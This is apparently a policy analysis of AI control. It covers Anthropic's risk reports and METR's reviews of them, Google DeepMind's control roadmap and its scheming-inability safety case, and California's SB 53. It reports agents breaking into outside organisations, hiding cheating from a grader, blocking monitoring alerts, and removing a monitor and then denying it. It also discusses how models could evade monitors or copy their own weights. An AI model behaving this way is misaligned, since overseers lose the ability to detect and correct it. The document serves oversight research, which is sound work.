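METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's view that each of the nine routes added little risk. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could act on misaligned goals and recognise tests almost by instinct, without writing down its reasoning. That would make the alignment tests less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

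METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR pointed out that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions. The low rating for those two routes may therefore have depended partly on Anthropic's precautions.

### Opus 4.6 and the weeks without an incident

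In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 arranged the arguments differently. It started with what experience and training incentives would lead one to expect, then gave the results of an alignment assessment, and then claimed that the model could not undermine that assessment. The pilot had used the model's weakness mainly as evidence that it could not carry out sabotage. The February report also used Opus 4.6's unreliability at complex tasks as evidence that it could not fake its way through the alignment tests.

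METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

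That reassurance looks weaker in hindsight because Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so METR's statement about public use could still be correct. In its review of the pilot, METR had already recommended that Anthropic do more to document incidents and share them with reviewers.

On 26 March, METR also published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member red-teamed part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence for judging a control argument than a review of a written report, because someone tried to defeat the safeguards.

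Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview separately assessed the model's capacity for opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model would need these abilities to get past monitors, so these assessments are more relevant to control than a general measure of how long a task the model can complete.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

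Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said its arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because of its uncertainty. The Next Web reports that the document covers the period up to 15 July and discloses an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release.

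The August report separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. The latter could appear only in certain contexts or run through all of a model's behaviour. In simplified form, Anthropic estimates each kind of risk by multiplying three things:

risk = chance of misalignment × harm it would cause × chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm

The first two terms describe the model, and the last is the control argument. Anthropic gives its judgements in words.

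| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the model | Claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown and severe, in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown and severe, throughout the model's behaviour | Very unlikely to exist | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated |

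Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against the model in the last row, which would be the most dangerous. In that case, it relies mainly on its belief that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

Most of these judgements also assume that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that assumption is wrong, good alignment test results are weaker evidence and the monitors catch less, so the terms in the formula may not be independent. If the tests have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and the safeguards have a 10% chance of missing what it does, multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can defeat both, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

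The control argument depends on whether the damage can be undone. For most reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors are running. It expects the monitors to detect at least one, and the company would then fix the problem. This doesn't work for a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, because a single success can't be undone, and each further attempt makes a success more likely. Suppose safeguards catch and stop each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, and the model tries 10 times. They would almost certainly catch at least one attempt, but they would stop all 10 only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

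Anthropic separately claims that harm from irreversible threats is also likely to be mitigated. It describes measures that block actions instead of reviewing them later, including security for model weights, sandboxes, code review, and classifiers.

The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July challenge the reasoning about reversible harm, because the company had missed them for months. They happened during evaluations, while this part of Anthropic's argument concerns internal use, but they still show that many attempts do not guarantee timely detection. Anthropic's evidence about known misalignment was also incomplete. When it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September, Anthropic had not yet assessed a separate incident that UK AISI had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

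The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may help find errors, but a control argument assumes that the model could be hostile, so the model's opinion can carry little weight in it.

### METR's reviews of October and November 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to a heading in thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

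METR's agreement doesn't show that the risk is low because of the safeguards. METR had reached a similar verdict on Opus 4 in 2025, giving a lot of weight to that model's limited capabilities, and had based its verdict on Opus 4.6 partly on an uneventful public release.

The October review was also not designed to determine how well the safeguards work. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from a report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence they are given, but they cannot check whether a monitor catches what the company says it catches. They are also less likely to find the kind of mistake that METR uncovered by asking questions in 2025.

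Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The veto right still makes a series of favourable reviews less informative, because outsiders might never see an unfavourable one.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), which concerned the danger from AI systems speeding up AI research. METR received extensive non-public data beyond the private version of the report, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

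METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they had not. METR had already objected to the February report's reasoning about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

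The two reviews show that a reviewer can agree with a rating and still dispute something that matters more in practice. They don't show that better access leads to sharper disagreement, because there are only two and they covered different subjects. Webull reports that crossing the threshold would trigger additional safeguards.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report too. thezvi noted that it had not and recommended that it do so next time.

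### Removing the control argument

Readers can test how much a risk report depends on control by removing the control argument and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the argument is evidence that the company has adopted control, but not that control makes the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, the company's case depends on its safeguards, and outsiders should demand strong evidence that they work.

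This would also answer one of METR's complaints about the pilot. METR wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which evidence would change the conclusion if it were wrong. METR did something similar for a different piece of evidence in its comment on Opus 4.6, saying it would be less confident without the weeks of public use.

Monitoring complicates the test because it both stops harm and provides evidence about how a model behaves. Anthropic can say it has seen no sign of covert misalignment partly because it monitors for it. A narrow version of the test removes only the claim that safeguards would prevent harm, while a wide version also removes what the company learned from monitoring.

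| Report | What remains after the narrow test | Does the rating stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4, 2025 | Unreliable at long, complex tasks; unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Yes for most routes; uncertain for sabotaged safety research and poisoned training data |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Expectations from earlier models; alignment assessment; weeks of public use | Probably, though METR found several supporting claims weak |
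| August 2026 | Known misalignment does little harm; severe unknown misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm; weak covert capabilities | Probably, if Anthropic's other claims are right |

These are judgements about the arguments, since neither Anthropic nor METR published a rating for a company with no safeguards. The result is clearest in the pilot, where METR thought that a model that could reliably do hour-long software tasks would probably still fall far short of the general capability needed to pose a sabotage risk. A model that weak would be fairly safe even under poor supervision, apart from the two routes where METR wanted to know more about Anthropic's precautions.

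For August, the narrow test does not affect Anthropic's claims about the models, and those claims alone would suggest a low risk. The wide test is harder to pass, because if Anthropic also had to discard what it had learned from monitoring, it would have less reason to believe that severe misalignment was absent. It would still have its experience of training the models and its alignment tests, but METR has repeatedly questioned how much such tests can rule out when models may recognise them.

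Safeguards can be useful even if the risk rating would be the same without them. They could reduce a small risk by four-fifths without changing its rating, because "low" covers a wide range. Building them early also gives a developer time to find faults before it has a dangerous model. But a rating that doesn't depend on the safeguards can't be used as proof that control has succeeded.

### Why stronger models should change the answer

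As models become more capable, the argument that they are unable to cause a catastrophe should stop being enough. In a hypothetical example, the model always has a 1% chance of attempting a catastrophe, and the developer accepts a total risk below 0.2%.

| Model | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
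| Weak | 1% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| More capable | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Strong | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Strong and good at evading safeguards | 90% | 80% | 0.9% | 0.72% |

Control reduces the risk from the two weaker models, but the developer could accept them without it. The strong model is acceptable only with control. The last model is unacceptable even with control, because it can defeat most of the safeguards as well as cause the harm. So there may be only a limited period in which a model's acceptability depends on control, which fits Redwood's hope that control could make the first very powerful systems safe enough to use.

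If better alignment cut the chance of an attempt from 1% to 0.1%, even the last model would pass without safeguards, at 0.09%. A developer making that argument would need good evidence that the model was aligned and had not simply learned to pass the tests.

Anthropic's evidence of inability already shows signs of weakening. The pilot relied partly on Opus 4 making clear errors in work that took more than tens of minutes, whereas Claude's 2026 break-ins happened during runs lasting many hours. A long run doesn't prove that a model is reliable, but it makes the old claim much harder to apply to newer models. Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations for automated research had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in capability. In 2025, METR had recommended developing ways to establish an upper bound on the capabilities of models that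 can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Either possibility could make a rating that now passes the removal test depend on safeguards, and a sudden change might do so between two reports.

Developers could show how much they rely on control by publishing two risk ratings for each model, one with safeguards and one without. A growing gap would show that they were relying on it more. If a much stronger model still had a low rating without safeguards, readers should look for new evidence of alignment. If there is none, the developer may be reusing an inability argument that no longer applies.

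### Candid risk reports or full safety cases

Anthropic presented its pilot risk report as an account of the existing level of risk, not as an argument for safety or a safety case. A company making a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, but in a risk report it can say that the risk is high or that it doesn't know how high it is.

Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to a proper safety case. If he is right, a company told to produce one might refuse, or might claim more than its evidence supports. A candid risk report would be more useful than a refusal or an overstated safety case, because governments, employees and other researchers could learn from it that the company was taking a serious risk and which safeguards were missing.

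The August report offers some support for this view. Anthropic raised its rating even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one, and it described several ways it could be wrong. A company that needed a favourable conclusion before it could use its model would have had more reason to play down these possible errors.

But admitting a risk doesn't reduce it. Under a safety-case requirement, a developer that can't rule out a catastrophe must wait, while in a risk report the rating may only change from "very low" to "low". This is a serious weakness if nothing obliges the company to act on a bad rating. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. In the exchange covered by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended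 the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility lets the company respond to circumstances its old policy did not foresee, but also lets it report a growing risk and carry on.

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage or misalignment as low or very low in the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and the August report, so none of them shows whether it would publish a much worse rating just before an important launch, with competitors, investors and regulators watching. The company might also choose a sympathetic reviewer or, if it kept a veto, block a critical review. Safety cases have the same problem when developers write them and choose who checks them, so a safety-case requirement would also need an independent reviewer with enough access to test the evidence.

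The removal test suggests when to ask for more than a risk report. While a model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards, a candid report with a well-tested inability argument is probably enough. Once the rating depends on safeguards, the developer should have to produce a full safety case, including results from a red team that tried to defeat those safeguards, before giving the model more access.

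## Google DeepMind: measures named in advance and a safety case under outside review

Google DeepMind has published far fewer results about its monitoring than OpenAI or Anthropic. But in June 2026, before publishing any figures, it announced how it would judge that monitoring. A year earlier, it released a safety case arguing that one of its models was unable to scheme. Outside reviewers have since examined the safety case in detail.

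### What the control plan promises

The company's AI Control Roadmap, a 35-page technical report, treats agents as possible insider threats. It sorts the threats into three groups, according to Kahn's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Loss of control includes a model setting up a hidden, unmonitored deployment. Work sabotage includes agents quietly degrading safety research, and direct harm includes stealing model weights or destroying important assets. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that the safeguards range from delayed alerts to limits on access and the ability to shut an agent down.

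These safeguards are supposed to become stricter as models improve. The roadmap has four levels of detection, which depend on how well a model can evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, which depend on how much harm it could do. Shah and Flynn write that the company currently monitors a model's visible reasoning, but that this won't be enough once models learn to hide their reasoning. Staff can review low-risk, reversible actions after the fact, but the most dangerous actions need safeguards that block them before they take effect.

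The plan therefore amounts to a promise that if a model reaches a given capability level, it will have the matching safeguards. Outsiders could check this if Google DeepMind published the level each model had reached and the date when the matching safeguards were running, but the announcement includes neither.

The promise is also provisional. The company labelled the roadmap "v0.1" and hopes to add it to its formal policy on severe risks once it matures. That policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), already moved in this direction in April, when version 3.1 added a threshold for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it is working in). In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

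Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds is acceptable on an inability argument: it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. If a model reaches the new threshold, the company can accept it by showing that safeguards reduce the risk enough for external use and high-risk internal use, or by judging that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second is an alignment argument, so a model could pass without any evidence that control works. The framework also ties its main capability assessment to the first external release, so it is unclear whether the company tests models before internal use, as in the earlier comparison of developers.

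Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* introduces Gram, an automated system that uses 17 starting scenarios to test whether models sabotage coding and research work. A reader commenting on the paper notes that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than 3.0 or 2.5, and asks whether it is less aligned or merely better at recognising opportunities to scheme. If it is less aligned, the company will find it harder to argue that dangerous tendencies are very unlikely. If it is instead better at recognising opportunities, an inability argument made for an older model is less likely to apply.

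### What is in use

The announcement mentions two working systems: the prototype that reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact and the live monitor for Gemini Spark. Flynn told Kahn that the company was "pretty far underway" with the roadmap and had some of it in production, including work on access control and monitoring. He did not say which agents these measures covered.

The figure of a million tasks doesn't measure coverage without the total number of tasks the company's agents performed. Google has about 185,000 employees. If a fifth of them each gave a coding agent five tasks per working day, they would assign a million tasks in just over a working week. The prototype may have covered a much smaller group of staff, in which case a million tasks would be more impressive.

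Most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, which is reassuring, but the company does not give the exact share or describe the rest. Intent is also hard to judge from a transcript. A scheming agent would have good reason to make sabotage look like a misunderstanding, so some of the most worrying cases could be classified as harmless.

Outside reviewers do not appear to have tested these claims. Diario TI found no published review of Google DeepMind's monitoring as of 30 October 2026, and later news coverage does not appear to mention one. A review of OpenAI's monitoring was published on 22 October 2026.

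### Coverage, recall and response time without figures

A company that picks its measures after seeing the results can pick the ones that make it look good. To prevent this, medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure before a trial begins. Google DeepMind has named coverage, recall and time-to-response as its measures, so readers would notice if its first set of results left one out. OpenAI's accounts of its coverage in March and October were hard to compare partly because the company had not committed to a single measure.

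However, the definitions leave a lot of room for choice. Shah and Flynn do not say how to count traffic when measuring coverage. Suppose agents run 990 short sessions of 10 actions each and 10 long sessions of 1,000 actions each. If the company monitors only the short sessions, it covers 99% of sessions but only about 50% of actions. Both figures fit the definition, and the long sessions are probably more dangerous.

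Recall has a similar problem because it combines different kinds of misbehaviour. Kahn reports that the roadmap describes sabotage by persuasion, in which an agent presents flawed results and hides the flaws, as among the hardest kinds of harm to detect. If a monitor caught 90% of 950 ordinary mistakes and 10% of 50 acts of sabotage, its overall recall would be 86%, even though it missed 45 of the 50 cases that matter most for control.

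The promises in the last column of this table are invented, but they show how the company could make each measure possible to check.

| Measure | What the announcement leaves open | A promise outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which agents count, and how to count their traffic | By a stated date, monitors review 99% of actions by agents that can change monitoring code |
| Recall | Which behaviours count, and how the company learns about those it missed | A red team stages 200 acts of sabotage, and the monitor flags at least 160 |
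| Time-to-response | When the clock starts and stops, and whether the figure is an average | Staff stop 95% of staged attacks within 10 minutes, including at night |

Without targets, the company could describe almost any result as good progress. It also needs dates, so that others can tell whether the plan is behind schedule. But a company that has only just started measuring recall may not know what is achievable, and it might choose an easy target if it had to name one now. It could publish its current figures first and set targets later. Even a poor first figure would be useful, because outsiders could compare it with the next one.

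### The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
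2. The model lacked at least one of these, as shown by its poor results on tests of both.

The argument depends on its first step, that the model would need both abilities to cause severe harm. If that is right, both sets of tests would have to be wrong for the argument to fail. Assuming a 10% chance that the model has each ability, independently, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But if there is a 20% chance that either ability alone is enough, the chance that the model could cause severe harm rises to nearly 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 19%, where 19% is the chance that it has at least one ability). Doubts about the first step can therefore matter more than doubts about any single test.

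Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill to succeed at sabotage. Barrett and colleagues had serious doubts about this argument. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for its premise, but the reviewers found only a short analogy.

As a counterexample, the reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone can react, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur would escape notice. Their other main example, a 2012 trading failure that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was less than half of the $1 billion they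 use as a threshold for severe harm.

### The model and the system around it

The reviewers' most important objection for AI control is that the safety case should make a claim about the whole deployed system. It relies mainly on tests of the model alone. Barrett and colleagues divide a realistic deployment into 11 components, including the model, its memory, the software that assembles its instructions, its tools and permissions, the monitors, and the people who can intervene.

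The rest of the system can supply an ability that the model lacks. A model may fail to work out where it is running or what it has access to in a test, but in real use its instructions might include this information, or it might build it up in memory over many sessions. The safety case's tests mostly covered single sessions, so they would miss knowledge built up across sessions.

The monitors and access limits in the surrounding system can also make the model safer. A test of the model alone cannot show which effect is larger. Google DeepMind partly addresses the objection in its current framework, where it says its evaluations seek to apply suitable scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks. To address it fully, the company would also have to test the permissions, monitors and human reviewers that will be in place when the model is used.

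The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were similar checks of whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim. In one of the others, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers also objected that nothing ruled out deliberate underperformance, a limitation Google DeepMind had acknowledged.

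Despite its name, the inability case is partly a control argument, because a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it closely enough to notice and stop it. Without effective oversight, the first step fails, and so does the removal test applied earlier to Anthropic's reports. The case therefore needs evidence about who reviews the model's work, how much they catch and how quickly they can intervene. Phuong and her colleagues did not provide this evidence, but published figures for coverage, recall and response time would supply much of it.

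### How far the review reaches

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not run the model or test its safeguards, so their criticism concerns the argument and the published evidence. The review was much narrower than the embedded review at OpenAI, but because the reviewers worked from a public paper, they could criticise it in detail without relying on confidential material that Google DeepMind might want to redact.

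It is unclear whether Google DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or published the case only as research. The model card cites it, which suggests that it was more than research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, and some of their demands, such as a full log of hazards, would be excessive for an exploratory paper. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to this company.

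The safety case does not define "severe harm" or set a maximum acceptable risk. It also does not specify whether "internal deployment" means within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, where a model might work on software used by billions of people.

The safety case gives only a loose expiry date, applying to immediate successors of the model within four months. On that basis, it would have lapsed around September 2025, about seven months before the review appeared in April 2026. In the meantime, the company had good reason to improve its models' planning and awareness of their surroundings, because these make agents more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to specify which changes in a model's behaviour or deployment would invalidate it.

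Much of the delay came from the reviewers working part-time. The review took about four person-months, which six people working full-time could in principle finish in three weeks. A review that short could finish before a deployment decision if the company supplied the material early enough. For a claim that depends on oversight, the reviewers ask for sample logs, monitor outputs and evidence that the safeguards were running in the setting the case covers. Google DeepMind could start with the coding agents its prototype has already reviewed and give reviewers this material privately, without publishing how the monitor works.

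## Uptake by governments, standards bodies and universities

Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about four months before California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety. Since then, governments have begun to require some of what developers used to do voluntarily.

Public bodies can support AI control by mentioning the problem, funding work on it, publishing guidance, imposing requirements or punishing developers that ignore them. These measures are stronger evidence of success if they call for safeguards that would work if a model tried to subvert them. Even a legal requirement may be weak evidence, because a developer could meet many such requirements while assuming that its models are cooperative.

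### What SB 53 requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model doesn't have to be released to meet this definition, so the law can apply to one that only the developer's staff use.

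The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe, among other things:

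- how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively internally";
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company.

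The first item names the threat that AI control is meant to address, so it goes beyond general risk management. But developers only have to describe their approach. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the state laws set no minimum standard of quality for safety practices. A developer could comply by writing that staff review some agent logs and discuss worrying results before giving more employees access. It would not need a red team, a coverage figure or a test result that would block internal use.

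The word "extensively" is more open to interpretation. OpenAI began with a limited rollout of its long-horizon model, and a trial like that might not count as extensive use. The separate duty to describe how the company manages risk from internal use applies even if that use is not extensive.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

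Tying the penalty to the company's own framework also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break than a promise to monitor 99% of agents' actions.

SB 53 may do more to keep companies honest about the safeguards they already have. It bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, which could include a false claim about monitoring coverage. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a company that checked its monitoring coverage properly and still got it wrong, but a company that never checked would have a weaker defence.

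It is less clear that the law changed what companies do. The Legislature itself found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that much of its framework for the law came from practices it had followed for years, and that the law's benefit was to stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 may show some influence. It covers some internal models that might circumvent oversight, in wording that closely resembles SB 53, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to include this.

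### When a developer must report a deceptive model

A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control or by someone accessing, changing or stealing model weights.

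The state has said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The other judgements in this table are readings of the statute based on what the companies have disclosed.

| Incident | Deception of the developer | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model works around its restrictions | None reported | Probably not |
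| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Some agents hid cheating from an automated grader | No, according to the state |
| A GPT-6.1 Sol agent blocks monitoring alerts | None reported | Probably not |
| A GPT-6 Astra agent removes a monitor and denies it | Yes, in its answer to the user | Possibly, if the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Claude breaks into outside organisations during tests | None reported | Probably not |

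The Astra case comes closest because it involved deception outside a test. But OpenAI could argue that a single agent removing a monitor from one project did little to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

The definition has a more serious gap. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the provisions on model weights and loss of control would not apply, because both require death or injury. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model had used deception. If the model had openly used a connection that staff had forgotten to close, the developer might have no duty to tell the state, even though it could not undo the copying.

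A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Neither deadline penalises slow detection. If Claude's false police tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, because the 72 days it took to discover the tip would not have counted. A company with poor monitoring could therefore file few reports without missing a deadline, so the number of reports is a poor measure of safety.

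### Private filings and the state's capacity to check them

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They could contain the best official evidence about AI control inside companies, but the public has no right to see them.

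| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, and the reasons for any major change | The public, with permitted redactions |
| Report on a newly released model, including summaries of risk assessments | The public, with permitted redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | The state |
| Critical incident report or protected employee disclosure | The state, which may pass it to certain other public bodies |
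| Annual summary of incidents, from 2027 | The Legislature and governor, in anonymised and combined form |

A model used only by staff does not trigger a public report, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Even the state may learn about a problem late. If a company finishes assessments at random times and sends summaries every three months, the state learns of each assessment about six and a half weeks after it is finished, on average. Transformer reports that one AI Science Advisor reviews these filings and can do little beyond alerting the Attorney General. The statute also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company's monitors or test its safeguards.

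Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, later amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last change matters for control because companies sometimes hire outsiders to test their safeguards. Another draft, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

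There are good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed account of how a company's safeguards failed could help an attacker, and companies may be more candid if they know rivals won't read the filing. These reasons don't explain why even the dates of assessments and the companies' overall ratings should be confidential, since neither would help an attacker much.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic design of California's SB 53. It argues that because AI changes quickly, detailed rules written too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safeguards and currently gives the state few ways to verify their claims, but the evidence it produces can inform later laws. The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation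 and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### The dispute over Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic has two documents on catastrophic risk. It said in late 2025 that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice. The compliance framework covers sabotage and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

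Nathan Calvin criticised this arrangement in the exchange covered by thezvi. He called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy and said that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also said that Anthropic was the first company to create such a separate document. Amodei defended the compliance framework, like the changes to the scaling policy, as necessary for flexibility.

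SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. If Anthropic puts a firm promise about internal deployment only in its voluntary policy, it may not face the same fine for breaking that promise. The law's ban on misleading statements could still apply if the company falsely claimed to have kept it.

SB 53, as worded, allows a company's legal framework to have no binding limits on internal deployment. The law requires the company to describe how it manages risk from internal use, but sets no limits itself. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has given California a description of its approach but few commitments that the state can enforce.

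Amodei's defence has some merit. A company that could be fined for breaking its promises may make only modest ones, and a voluntary document lets it promise more. But the company can also weaken that document when a promise becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development from its scaling policy. If the company kept specific promises about internal monitoring for a few years, it could move them into the legal framework with little loss of flexibility. Moving them would be better evidence of commitment than either document is now.

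Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's record of supporting state laws, including SB 53, and said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in September 2026, critics objected that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would override parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company planned to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

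Under the draft, the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. This power would be stronger than anything in SB 53. Calvin thought the draft set an enormously high bar for blocking a model, so the power's value would depend on how much evidence courts demanded. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress replaced state laws with a standard that courts rarely applied, the country could end up with weaker rules.

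### New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Transformer reports that its text on internal use is nearly identical to California's. Both laws have the same weakness, since a developer could describe its approach without testing its safeguards against a hostile model. However, New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could specify what companies must put in their reports.

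Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. How useful the audits are for control will depend on how specific the plan's commitments are. If a company commits to a detection rate of 80% against a red team, an auditor can examine the results, whereas a commitment to "robust monitoring" lets the auditor confirm that a monitoring system exists but learn little about whether it works. Together with a penalty for breaking the plan, audits could make companies more cautious about including figures.

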